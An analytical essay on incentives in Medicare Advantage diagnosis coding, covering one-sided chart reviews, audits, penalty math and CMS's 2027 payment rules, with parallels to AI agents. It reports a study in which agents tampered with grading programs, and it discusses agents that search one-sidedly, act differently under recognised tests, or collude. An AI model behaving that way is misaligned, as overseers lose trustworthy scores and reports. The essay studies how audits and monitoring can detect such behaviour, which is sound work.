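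In this example, chance decides who has evidence, but an agent that chooses its own searches can choose to stay uninformed. If it never checks for unsupported codes, it can truthfully say that it knows of none. An agent that checked thoroughly and found none would want to show that it had checked, but it can't unless someone can verify its search. If agents could prove what they had searched, refusing to do so would count against them, and unraveling could start again.

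The payer could instead assume that every insurer searches only for diagnoses to add. In the add-only example, where the list holds 1,080 diagnoses and the true total is 1,000, cutting payments by 7.4% would give the right amount. But an insurer that also searched for diagnoses to delete, and submitted an accurate total of 1,000, would be paid for only 926. The discount would therefore give it a reason to stop looking for deletions. CMS's uniform cut to risk scores has the same weakness.

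Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. This inference works only if the buyer knows how many facts there are. Similarly, three favorable documents from an agent are much stronger evidence if it opened three than if it opened 200.

### What a sample of results can reveal

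An auditor who checks only the 80 diagnoses from the add-only search will find no errors, because all 80 are true. A random sample of all 1,080 entries would do better, since 100 of them (9.3%) are unsupported. The table compares four insurers. Each starts with 100 true diagnoses missing, and each search catches 80% of the errors it looks for.

| Starting list | Search | Errors among additions | Unsupported share of final list | Total against the truth |
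|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 supported, 100 unsupported | None | No additions | 10.0% | Correct |
| 900 supported, 100 unsupported | Add-only | None | 9.3% | 8% too high |
| 900 supported, 100 unsupported | Two-way | None | 2.0% | Correct |
| 900 supported, 500 unsupported | Two-way | None | 9.3% | 8% too high |

The second and fourth insurers end up with the same numbers of supported and unsupported codes, so an auditor can't tell them apart by sampling their final entries. One never looked for unsupported codes, while the other removed 400 of them from a much worse initial list.

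The unsupported share can also fall while the total becomes less accurate. The add-only search added true diagnoses, which lowered the share from 10.0% to 9.3% but took the total from correct to 8% too high. To measure the overpayment, an auditor must count missing diagnoses as well as unsupported ones.

In July 2026, UnitedHealth said that an outside review had found support in medical records for almost 97% of the diagnoses from its HouseCalls home visits (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported*). That is evidence against the accusation that the visits generate false diagnoses. But a review of these diagnoses cannot show whether the company removed older diagnoses that the visits cast doubt on.

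### Auditing the search itself

A search log is the most direct evidence of how an agent worked, as long as the agent doesn't write it. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested AI agents whose task was to train a prediction model and improve its score. The test software records which files the agents' programs open and recalculates each score using a clean copy of the grading program, which the agents can't edit.

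Agents built on two small language models tried to change the grading program in half of their runs without being told to. None of their programs opened the forbidden test data during training. Scoring with a clean copy of the grading program made the tampering useless but raised the median running time by 25–31%. The models were weak by current standards, so the 50% rate is a poor guide to newer agents' behavior.

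The experiment also shows why an auditor needs both the recalculated score and the log. In 11 of 240 control runs without protections, the reported score differed from the recalculated one even though the agent had changed nothing. The researchers called these cases inconclusive instead of counting them as cheating. The mismatch showed that something was wrong, but they needed the log to rule out tampering.

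Unlike tampering, which leaves a record of something the agent did, a one-sided search has to be detected from what the agent didn't do. In the example, the log would show 1,000 searches for missing diagnoses and none for unsupported ones. The log must also cover what happens after the search. A log of the reading by UnitedHealth's coders would have looked two-sided, because the asymmetry came later, in how the company used their lists.

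An auditor can measure what an agent's search catches by planting errors in test records, such as 20 missing diagnoses and 20 unsupported codes. An agent that looks for both and catches 80% of errors would find about 16 of each. An agent that looks only for missing diagnoses, with the same catch rate, would find about 16 of those and none of the unsupported codes. Even five planted unsupported codes would be informative, because an agent that catches 80% of such errors would miss all five only about three times in 10,000.

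The auditor knows how many errors of each kind were planted, so this test avoids a problem with real charts, where a lack of deletions may simply mean that there was little to delete. However, the planted errors must be about equally hard to find, and deletions usually require more reading. The auditor can then ask the agent directly about the unsupported codes it missed, as Liu and Gao did with language models that audit software. If the agent recognizes that these codes are unsupported when asked, it was able to identify them but did not look for them.

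Replay, which runs fresh copies of an AI agent under different conditions, can reveal choices that depend on the results, such as stopping after favorable findings or rechecking only unfavorable ones. But an agent that never looks for unsupported codes behaves the same way whatever the records contain, so a replay that changes only the records would miss the omission. The auditor would have to change the reward as well. If copies looked for unsupported codes when trained in a setting where deletions earned money, but not when trained in one where deletions lost money, the reward would be the likely cause.

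### How Medicare audits diagnoses

Medicare mainly audits results. According to *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million* (2026), a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), CMS's main way of correcting payments for unsupported codes is its audit program, risk adjustment data validation (RADV).

CMS chooses insurers for audit by focusing on condition categories that are more likely to contain errors. It asks for medical records for a sample of members, and the insurer may send several records for each diagnosis. Reviewers then check whether the records support the codes. This check doesn't show whether the insurer ever looked for codes to delete, and CMS does not intend the audits to find every wrong code.

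The amount CMS can recover depends on whether it extrapolates, which means using the sample to estimate overpayments across an entire contract. If CMS samples 200 of a contract's 50,000 members and finds an average overpayment of $100, it recovers $20,000 without extrapolation and $5 million with it. In January 2023, CMS adopted a rule that allowed extrapolation and dropped an adjustment that would have reduced the recoveries.

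Insurers argue that they are owed the adjustment. WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* (2025) explains that CMS uses traditional Medicare claims, which are largely unaudited, to calculate what each condition costs. If 100 patients in traditional Medicare have a code for a condition that adds $3,000 to a patient's costs, but only 90 have the condition, the average extra cost per code is $2,700, and CMS pays insurers that amount for each code. An insurer with the same error rate receives $270,000 for 100 codes, which equals the cost of its 90 real cases. If an audit takes back the payments for the other ten codes, the insurer keeps $243,000 and is underpaid.

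This argument has force for errors that are as common in traditional Medicare as in the insurer's own data, but it does not justify letting the insurer keep the money for errors above traditional Medicare's rate.

On September 25, 2025, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, threw out the 2023 rule in a case brought by Humana. He ruled that CMS's reasons for dropping the adjustment were not a "logical outgrowth" of those in its 2018 proposal (Crowell & Moring, *Court Vacates CMS’s 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits*, 2025). The decision concerned procedure and did not address whether the rule was good (Milliman, *Federal court vacates 2023 CMS final rule on RADV audits*, 2025). The government appealed (Georgetown Law, *Humana Inc. et al v. Kennedy et al*).

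Four months before the ruling, CMS had announced plans to expand from about 60 audits a year to auditing all of its roughly 550 contracts, and from about 35 records per audit to as many as 200. These figures come from *The Wild West of Medicare Advantage*, a paper by Norwood, a company that sells coding and documentation services. Shortly after the ruling, Norwood reported that CMS had not resumed its audits.

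On November 16, 2026, CMS proposed new audit rules. It estimates that they could recover an average of about $9 billion per payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). The public can comment on the proposal until January 19, 2027.

The inspector general runs separate audits. In September 2026, it reported almost $180 million in overpayments over two years to a Humana plan and a UnitedHealthcare plan (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). Five more audits bear more directly on add-only reviews (HHS OIG, *Audits of Medicare Part C Unlinked Chart Review Diagnosis Codes*). They cover people whose insurers were paid more because of chart review records that don't identify a visit. The auditors will check all the codes submitted for these people,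 not only the added ones. The inspector general expects to finish these audits in fiscal year 2027.

### The 97 stroke codes

The inspector general's May 2026 audit examined acute strokes, which require emergency hospital treatment. If a patient sees a doctor months later, the correct code is usually "history of stroke," which brings the insurer no extra payment.

In 2020, 773,999 Medicare Advantage members had an acute stroke code. The auditors selected the 240,401 whose code came from a doctor on one to five dates and who had no acute stroke on any hospital record that year. They randomly sampled 100 of these members, of whom 97 were in the kinds of plan the audit covered. If one coder found no support for the diagnosis, a second read the same record, and a supervisor settled any disagreement.

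None of the 97 codes had support. In 68 cases the record described an earlier stroke, and in 22 it did not support an acute stroke at all. One record was illegible, one came from a pharmacist, whose notes do not count, and one supported a different condition, for which Medicare would have paid more. Insurers could not find the other four records. From this sample, HHS OIG estimated that Medicare overpaid insurers by $462 million in 2021, with a 90% confidence interval of $442 million to $477 million.

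The inspector general calls the overpayments "potential" because the auditors read only the records of the visits that produced the codes. Other records, which the insurer could have submitted in a RADV audit, might have supported some of the codes. But such support seems unlikely for an acute stroke with no hospital record.

With 97 failures out of 97, the true failure rate in the selected group is probably above 97%. But the auditors chose that group because they expected its codes to be wrong, so the result is weak evidence about other codes. The group made up 31% of members with an acute stroke code. If every code outside it were correct, the error rate for all acute stroke codes would be about 31%. The result is also compatible with any error rate for diabetes codes. By contrast, when CMS audited some of the codes that UnitedHealth's coders had not listed, it found support for about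 89% of them.

A targeted sample helps find money and fix a known problem, but estimating the overall error rate requires a random sample of all codes, or a targeted sample combined with a random sample of the rest.

The stroke errors also do not prove that insurers searched one way. HHS OIG's *Incorrect Acute Stroke Diagnosis Codes Submitted by Traditional Medicare Providers* covers the same mistake by doctors in traditional Medicare. The insurers' procedures are better evidence. Of the 63 insurers responsible for the 97 codes, 59 told the auditors that they tried to prevent wrong stroke codes, but only 25 said they had procedures to find and correct those already submitted.

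The auditors found these codes without reading charts, by comparing doctors' records with hospital records, both of which the insurers had sent to CMS. An insurer that searches prescriptions for signs of unrecorded diabetes could run a similar search for strokes coded without a hospital visit. The inspector general recommended that CMS block payment for such codes automatically or tell insurers not to submit them. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and the HHS OIG page for the audit lists it as unimplemented.

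### How large must the penalty be?

The threat of an audit could make an insurer look for unsupported codes, but only if the expected penalty exceeds the cost of the search. In the earlier example, searching a record for deletions costs $20 and has an 8% chance of finding an unsupported code worth $1,000.

Let *a* be the probability that an audit catches an unsupported code that the insurer has left in place. Let *r* be the repayment multiple, meaning the total the insurer must then repay, divided by what it received for the code. Searching and deleting avoids that repayment:

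- cost of searching = $20 + 0.08 × $1,000 = $100
- repayment avoided = 0.08 × *a* × *r* × $1,000 = $80 × *a* × *r*

Searching pays only if $80 × *a* × *r* is more than $100, so *a* × *r* must exceed 1.25. When audits catch 5% of unsupported codes, searching pays only if the insurer has to repay more than 25 times what it received.

This threshold reflects both the lost payment and the cost of looking. An insurer profits from deleting a code it already knows is unsupported whenever *a* × *r* exceeds 1. If *a* × *r* is between 1 and 1.25, the insurer would delete unsupported codes it happened to find but would not look for more.

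| Chance that an audit catches the code | Multiple needed to delete a known error | Multiple needed to search for errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 11% | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| 5% | 20 | 25 |
| 1% | 100 | 125 |

If the insurer only had to return the original payment, searching would not be worthwhile even if an audit were certain, because the insurer could save the $20 by leaving the search to the auditor. If it had to repay double, as is standard in False Claims Act settlements, searching would be worthwhile only if the chance of being caught exceeded 62.5%.

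The rarer the errors, the higher the threshold. For a search that costs *c* and has a chance *h* of finding a code worth *v*:

- *a* × *r* must exceed 1 + *c* / (*h* × *v*)

If the list has only 20 unsupported codes instead of 100, *h* falls to 0.016 and the threshold rises to 2.25. At a 5% audit rate, the repayment multiple would then have to exceed 45.

Extrapolation greatly increases *a*. If CMS audited every contract every year but recovered money only for the 200 members it sampled out of 50,000, each code would have a 0.4% chance of costing the insurer anything, and the multiple would have to exceed 312. With extrapolation, each unsupported code raises the expected repayment by its full value, as if CMS had checked them all, so a multiple just above 1.25 is enough. At the older rate of about 60 audits among 550 contracts, *a* would be about 11% with extrapolation, so the multiple would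 have to be about 11.5.

A 25-fold repayment would also punish insurers for honest mistakes. Insurers could not find four of the 97 records in the stroke audit. At a 5% audit rate, an insurer that loses 4% of its records would pay an average of $50 for every correct $1,000 code. It might then not submit true diagnoses that are hard to document.

If CMS fined the insurer only for skipping the search, the insurer would not pay for doctors' errors or lost pages. If CMS inspected the search logs for 5% of records, a fine of more than $2,000 for each unchecked record it found would, on average, outweigh the $100 that the insurer saves by not looking. CMS would also need to plant errors to catch token searches.

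These calculations assume that the insurer cares only about average profit. Fear of bad publicity or a fraud case would lower the multiple needed. Norwood reports that reviews at LifePoint Health, a hospital group, removed 18,786 unsupported conditions from records in 2024, while a separate process before visits led doctors to document 13,628 additional conditions. Norwood presents the removals as protection against audits. Norwood sells such programs and reports no comparison group, so the figures show only that an organization with a financial interest in diagnoses can remove many of them.

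### Whistleblowers

An audit of results lacks evidence about the search, but employees can supply it. They know what instructions coders received, which comparisons the company chose not to make, and what happened to warnings. Former employees brought the Poehling case and part of the Aetna case. Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* lists whistleblowers among the risks insurers still face after the 2025 ruling.

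In the calculation above, whistleblowers raise the chance of being caught. Suppose an insurer faces a 5% chance of an audit and, independently, a 10% chance that an employee reports its add-only reviews. If either leads to repayment for all the unsupported codes, *a* is 14.5% and the multiple needed falls from 25 to 8.6. The chance of a report probably varies widely between companies, and a report must still hold up in a lawsuit that may last more than a decade, as Poehling has.

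An AI agent that has learned to search one-sidedly may have no colleague who knows about it. Its developers may never have discussed deletions, in which case there would be no instruction to leak. Someone could still report the problem after seeing the search logs or the training reward, if the developers keep these records and employees outside the project can read them.

### Adapting to a known audit

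An agent that knows what an audit will check can improve those items and leave the rest alone. The inspector general publishes a toolkit that identifies diagnosis codes at high risk of error, and 12 of the 63 insurers in the stroke audit said they had begun to use it for stroke codes. One insurer said it had started removing acute stroke codes that did not appear on an inpatient hospital record. Norwood advises clients to review every heart attack, stroke and other acute condition recorded in a doctor's office. These steps make the audited codes more accurate, but insurers have no similar reason to check codes that auditors ignore. If depression codes have no chance of being audited, no repayment multiple will give an insurer a reason to search for unsupported ones.

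An insurer can also change what the auditor will find. The government alleged that Kaiser had doctors add diagnoses to the notes of past visits, which would make the chart agree with the code. Adding true diagnoses lowers the unsupported share of the list, as the add-only example showed. Norwood similarly tells its clients that if they capture every eligible condition, any money an audit takes back will be a smaller percentage of their revenue.

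An AI agent could search for both favorable and unfavorable evidence only when it recognizes a test. An auditor can make this harder by mixing records that contain planted errors with ordinary ones and comparing the agent's logs for the two groups. If the agent checks for unsupported codes in 90% of the test records but 5% of the others, it is treating the test records differently.

CMS could limit the same problem among insurers by choosing some codes at random from all categories, after insurers have submitted their data. Random checks recover less money per chart than targeted ones, because most of the codes they cover are probably correct. But they give every unsupported code some chance of being caught and provide the general error rate that the stroke audit could not.

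## Which rewards make it worth looking both ways?

An audit adds a penalty to a reward that still favors additions, but another approach is to change the reward itself. In the running example, a search costs $20, a code is worth $1,000, and a search in either direction finds an error in 8% of records. An insurer therefore earns an average of $60 a record by looking for additions and loses an average of $100 by looking for deletions. The four other rewards in the table remove that difference, but each creates a new way to earn money without improving the list.

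| What earns the reward | Search for additions | Search for deletions | New way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each code on the list ($1,000) | $60 | −$100 | Add-only review |
| Each verified correction ($1,000) | $60 | $60 | Create errors in order to correct them; delete codes on weak evidence |
| Accuracy of the final list, measured on a sample | $60 | $60 | Exploit the reviewers' mistakes |
| Each search ($20) | $0 | $0 | Open records without reading them |
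| Findings on one side only, with a separate agent for each side ($1,000) | $60 for one agent | $60 for the other | Overlook support on purpose; collude |

### Equal pay for additions and deletions

Paying for deletions is risky because the evidence for a deletion is usually a failure to find support for the code. In an earlier example, a coder did not list 280 of 1,000 submitted codes. Of those 280, 100 were unsupported and 180 were correct. An agent that received $1,000 for every deletion would earn $280,000 by deleting all 280.

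Even if a checker rejects the 180 wrongful deletions, the agent still earns $100,000 by proposing all 280. A fine of more than about $556 per rejected deletion stops this, because 180 fines then total more than $100,000. With a fine of $1,000, a deletion is worth proposing only if the agent is more than 50% sure of it, so the agent has a reason to read further. *EchoSpec*'s penalty for wrong answers works the same way.

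Verification does not prevent churning, in which an agent adds errors so that it can be paid to remove them. An agent that can influence the original list could enter 100 false codes, remove them at the next review and collect $100,000, because each removal is a genuine correction. Charging the agent $1,000 for each error it introduces would cancel the gain, but only if someone can trace each error to the agent. The agent could still profit if a partner entered the false codes.

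Equal pay also works badly for an insurer that loses income with every deletion. If Medicare paid it a bounty for each deleted code, a search for deletions would earn the insurer 0.08 × (bounty − $1,000) − $20. The search would be profitable only if the bounty exceeded $1,250, so Medicare would spend more than it saved. A bounty just above $250 would be enough for a contractor or an AI agent with no stake in the codes. But whoever sets that reward must want an accurate list, and an insurer would lose income by hiring a contractor to delete codes.

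### A score for the accuracy of the final list

An agent gains nothing by creating errors if its reward depends on how few remain at the end. But counting all the remaining errors would mean repeating the whole review. Suppose instead that trusted reviewers check 100 of the 1,000 records, chosen at random after the agent has finished, and the agent loses $10,000 for each error they find. Each error has a 10% chance of being in the sample, so correcting it is worth $1,000 on average, and a search in either direction earns $60.

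The agent's pay now depends partly on luck. If a two-way search leaves 40 errors, about four would be in the sample, but chance would typically move the pay up or down by about $19,000, compared with an expected gain of $120,000 from the 2,000 searches. If reviewers checked only ten records and charged $100,000 per error, the typical swing would be about $62,000. A person might refuse such a contract, and an AI agent would learn more slowly from a score that noisy.

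Reviewers' mistakes can also make the reward one-sided. If they overlook 20% of documented diagnoses, they count 20% of correct additions as errors. A correct addition is then worth only $600 on average, and searching for additions earns $28 a record. Searching for deletions still earns $60, because reviewers who overlook diagnoses still find no support for an unsupported code.

An agent that could predict the reviewers' mistakes would have a much worse incentive. The reviewers would overlook the support for 180 of the 900 correct codes on the original list. If the agent knew which ones, perhaps because the reviewers skip handwritten notes, it could gain $180,000 on average by deleting all 180, more than it would earn from the entire honest search. The sample is therefore useful only if the reviewers read complete records carefully and the agent cannot learn their habits.

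### Flat pay for effort

If the agent is paid $20 per search regardless of what it finds, it breaks even in both directions and has no financial reason to prefer additions. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why such weak incentives can be the best available when a worker divides attention among several tasks, some of which are hard to measure. For example, teachers who receive bonuses for test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not cover.

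Their formal example is a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail or helpful advice. In the model, the job is worthless without some of this unmeasured effort, and the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus. The homeowner has three options:

- With a bonus for punctuality, the contractor puts all effort into finishing on time, and the job is worthless.
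- With a penalty for punctuality, the contractor ignores the deadline and does less work overall.
- With a fixed fee, the contractor does the amount of work that needs no bonus and divides it as the homeowner asks.

The fixed fee is best, even if the contractor does not mind financial risk.

Chart review resembles this example because additions are easy to verify, while a careful search that finds no unsupported codes looks much like no search at all. But additions have some value on their own, so the best bonus for them need not be zero. If the worker does not mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula amounts to:

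- best reward for the measured task = its value − (value of the unmeasured task × how much of it each extra unit of measured work displaces)

In the running example, a search in either direction corrects errors worth $80 on average. If each extra search for additions displaces half a search for deletions, the best reward is $80 − 0.5 × $80 = $40. If each displaces a whole search for deletions, the best reward is zero.

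Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure and belongs to the company. A franchisee owns that value and so has a reason to protect it.

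The argument for flat pay assumes that the agent will do some unmeasured work without being rewarded. A salaried coder might check old codes out of professional pride. An AI agent would have to rely on its existing habits, which a reward that ignores findings and doesn't penalize searches would leave unchanged. That would protect a model that already searches for evidence on both sides, but it wouldn't help one like GPT-5.6 Luna, which rarely found counter-evidence once a user had suggested a wrong answer.

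Flat pay also rewards token searches. If opening a record and glancing at it costs $1, the agent keeps $19 each time. The payer would need the search logs and planted errors described in the previous section to detect this.

Another remedy is to divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two workers can do better by giving one the easiest tasks to measure and strong incentives, and the other the hardest tasks to measure and weak incentives. An insurer could pay one coder a commission for adding codes and another a salary for checking existing ones. The commission would no longer draw anyone away from checking, but two people would have to read each chart. The first coder might also read too fast, since the same person would still have to balance speed and care when looking for codes to add.

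### Two agents with opposite rewards

An employer can also assign each side to a different agent and reward each agent for winning. Dewatripont and Tirole modeled this arrangement, which resembles a trial with a prosecutor and a defense lawyer. As Beniers and colleagues restate the model, a decision-maker can move in either direction or keep the status quo. For a patient's record, that means raising the payment, lowering it or leaving it alone. An agent that searches for evidence on one side finds either proof or nothing. Since nobody can prove to a court how hard an agent searched or what it found, its pay can depend only on the decision.

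A single agent paid this way has little reason to search for evidence on both sides, because proof on both sides cancels out. Paying it for the status quo as well does not solve the problem. The agent would look for an unsupported code after finding a missing one only if that payment exceeded the reward for a change, and it could then collect the payment without searching at all.

When there are two agents, each searches one side and is paid only if the decision goes its way. With the chart-review figures, an agent wins when it finds an error and its opponent does not, which happens in 0.08 × 0.92 = 7.36% of records. A reward of about $272 ($20 / 0.0736) therefore covers the average cost of its search. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, this arrangement gets both sides fully investigated without paying the agents more than their costs.

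Beniers and colleagues found that this fails if one agent can find evidence while the other is still looking. The second agent can then at best restore the status quo, so it stops searching unless it is also paid for that outcome. But paying for the status quo sometimes lets agents collect without searching, which raises the total cost. Having the agents take turns avoids this problem. The second agent's contract can then depend on what the first one found, and at the chart-review figures the second agent needs $250 for a finding that changes the decision. However, taking turns slows the process or reduces the amount of searching.

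*Partisan Advocates*, a later theoretical paper, finds that agents who already favor one side cost less to hire than impartial ones, including when pay can depend on the information they provide.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) point out in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that the decision-maker must be able to commit to paying by outcome. The agents must also be unable to forge or hide evidence. An agent looking for additions can produce a passage from the chart, but an agent looking for deletions usually reports that it found no support, which it can do without reading carefully.

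One fix is to treat a proposed deletion as a challenge and reward the opposing agent for finding a passage that supports the code, which a judge could check. Careless challenges would often fail. However, both agents would miss support on a page absent from the chart, and two copies of the same AI model might overlook the same passage. The agents could also collude, with one adding false codes for the other to remove.

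### How the standard of proof changes what agents submit

The payer also affects an agent's incentives by deciding how much evidence to demand. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models a regulator that approves a product if a trial's p-value is below a threshold. The company has a private estimate of how well its product works, and it decides whether to run a trial and how large to make it. It earns revenue only if the regulator approves the product.

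A looser threshold makes approval easier, so companies bring forward weaker products. A product exactly as good as the existing ones passes by luck with a probability equal to the threshold, which gives a simple break-even rule:

- critical threshold = cost of the smallest trial and other fixed costs / revenue if approved

Suppose a drug would earn $5 billion if it passed and the costs are $650 million, about the median fixed cost that Hossain and colleagues cite for cancer drugs. The critical threshold is 13%. At the usual 5% threshold, a drug no better than existing ones would earn $250 million on average, so the company would not test it. But the company also would not test a slightly better drug with a 10% chance of passing, which would earn $500 million on average.

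Below the critical threshold, agents submit no ineffective products, but they also withhold some effective ones. Lowering the threshold further loses more effective products without excluding any more ineffective ones. In the model, the regulator's best threshold is therefore never below the critical one, but it may be higher if missing effective products is harmful enough.

A regulator that looks only at submitted products can misread the effect of its rule. When it loosens the threshold, slightly effective products enter testing and often fail. The failure rate among the effective products it tests can therefore rise, even though fewer effective products go unapproved overall.

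The threshold deters weak claims only if testing them is expensive. An AI analysis costs about $1.68 at the rate Miao and colleagues reported. If a significant result earned $1,000, testing a nonexistent effect on fresh data would be profitable at any threshold above about 0.17%. The model also assumes that the company reports its one trial honestly, so it does not cover an agent that tries many analyses of the same data and reports the best.

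### Medicare's new rule for unlinked reviews

Medicare will soon require more evidence for some added diagnoses. CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) excludes from risk scores any diagnosis on an unlinked chart review record, which does not identify a visit. The rule takes effect with 2027 payments, which depend on diagnoses from 2026. Insurers may still submit unlinked records, but most will no longer earn anything from them.

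The main exception covers people who were with a different Medicare Advantage insurer the year before, because the new insurer may not have records of their earlier visits. It does not cover people who came from traditional Medicare.

In the running example, an addition is still worth $1,000 if the insurer can link it, but is now worth nothing if the insurer can't. A search that finds only additions the insurer can't link loses $20 a record. Searching for additions is still profitable if the insurer can link more than a quarter of those found, since 0.08 × 0.25 × $1,000 equals the $20 cost. Looking for unsupported codes that still affect payment loses $100 a record, as before.

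How many additions insurers can link is uncertain. Insurers submitted 88.8 million unlinked records in 2023. CMS tried to match them to reported visits by patient, billing provider and dates within three days, and about 85% matched no visit. If only 15% of new findings could be linked, searching for additions would lose $8 a record in the example. But CMS believes that most of the unlinked records either belong to visits that insurers should have reported or can be linked to ones they did report, so insurers may be able to restore many of the diagnoses by submitting better data.

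One commenter warned that insurers would do this by converting unlinked reviews into linked ones. CMS replied that it had not designed the rule to achieve a particular reduction in risk scores. It wants to know which visit produced each diagnosis so it can check whether the visit meets its requirements. By that standard, a conversion succeeds if it correctly identifies the visit, even if the insurer's payment does not change.

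In a linked review, an insurer can still read a chart, attach a missing diagnosis to the right visit and never check the codes already on file. Some commenters asked CMS to exclude diagnoses from linked reviews too, but the final rule still counts those diagnoses. The inspector general estimated that linked reviews produced most of insurers' net gain from chart reviews for 2017.

### Why a uniform cut does not change the search

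CMS is also keeping its 5.9% cut to every plan's risk scores for 2027, which reduces the value of a $1,000 code to $941. Searching for additions then earns about $55 a record instead of $60, and searching for deletions loses about $95 instead of $100. Searching for additions would lose money only if the cut exceeded 75%.

An insurer cannot reduce its own cut by adding fewer codes. Suppose one insurer's coding matches traditional Medicare's, while another's raises its risk scores by 10%. After the cut, the first is underpaid by 5.9% and the second is still overpaid by about 3.5%. The cut lowers total spending, but each insurer is still better off adding a code.

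Several commenters asked CMS to use tiers, with larger cuts for insurers that code more. CMS answered that the uniform minimum set by law was sufficient for 2027. Tiers would discourage extra codes mainly near a boundary, where one more could trigger a larger cut for all of an insurer's members. A cut that rose smoothly with each insurer's own coding would avoid these jumps. But if it took back the full value of every extra code, insurers would lose $20 on a search in either direction and have no financial reason to correct their lists. Such a cut would also take back money for true diagnoses, including from insurers whose members really are sicker.

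| Payment rule in the example | Search for additions | Search for deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Full payment for every code | $60 | −$100 |
| Uniform 5.9% cut | $55 | −$95 |
| Unlinked additions excluded, none can be linked | −$20 | −$100 |
| Unlinked additions excluded, all can be linked | $60 | −$100 |
| Cut that takes back the full value of each insurer's extra codes | −$20 | −$20 |

The exclusion rows leave out the 5.9% cut, to show the effect of each rule separately.

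### Expected savings and insurers' objections

In its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), CMS expects the exclusion to lower average payments by 1.53%. Without the exception for people who switch insurers, the reduction would have been 1.78%. Total payments will still rise by 2.48%, or more than $13 billion, which implies that the exclusion will save about $8 billion. That is roughly a third of the $24 billion that MedPAC attributed to chart reviews alone in 2023, though the estimates cover different years and use different methods.

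CMS also expects the underlying coding trend to raise risk scores by 2.50%, which would bring the total increase to 4.98%. One year of that trend would more than offset the exclusion. Some of the savings may also disappear if insurers link or resubmit the excluded diagnoses.

Most commenters opposed a rule that would exclude all unlinked reviews, with no exceptions. They argued that insurers cannot always link a valid diagnosis to a visit, especially when they lack another company's data. They also argued that the rule would hurt smaller and regional plans. Some said that a chronic condition may not produce a claim every year, so the rule would make sick patients look healthier than they are. Many asked for a delay or a gradual start.

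CMS accepted the argument about missing data only for people who switch insurers. It rejected the argument about claims because insurers must report every service to CMS, whether or not it produced a claim. That reasoning works when a visit took place, but not when an insurer knows about a chronic condition only from an old record. Such a diagnosis should not have raised the payment anyway, because CMS's rules require a face-to-face visit during the relevant year.

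Commenters objected to the 5.9% cut for opposite reasons. Some wanted a larger cut, citing MedPAC's estimates of overpayment. Others cited research showing that the coding gap had narrowed and warned that further reductions could leave plans underfunded.

The industry had more success against another part of the proposal. CMS had planned to use more recent data to recalculate how much each condition adds to payments, but postponed this after a lobbying campaign that included thousands of identical letters, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments as CMS Backs Off* (2026). CMS said the delay would give insurers more time to adjust to the previous update.

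It is still unknown how the exclusion affects the way insurers search. They have until at least January 31, 2028 to submit their data for 2027 payments. A fall in unlinked additions by then would not show that insurers were searching in a more balanced way, since they could have switched to linked additions. A rise in deletions among insurers whose charts contain similar numbers of unsupported codes would be better evidence.
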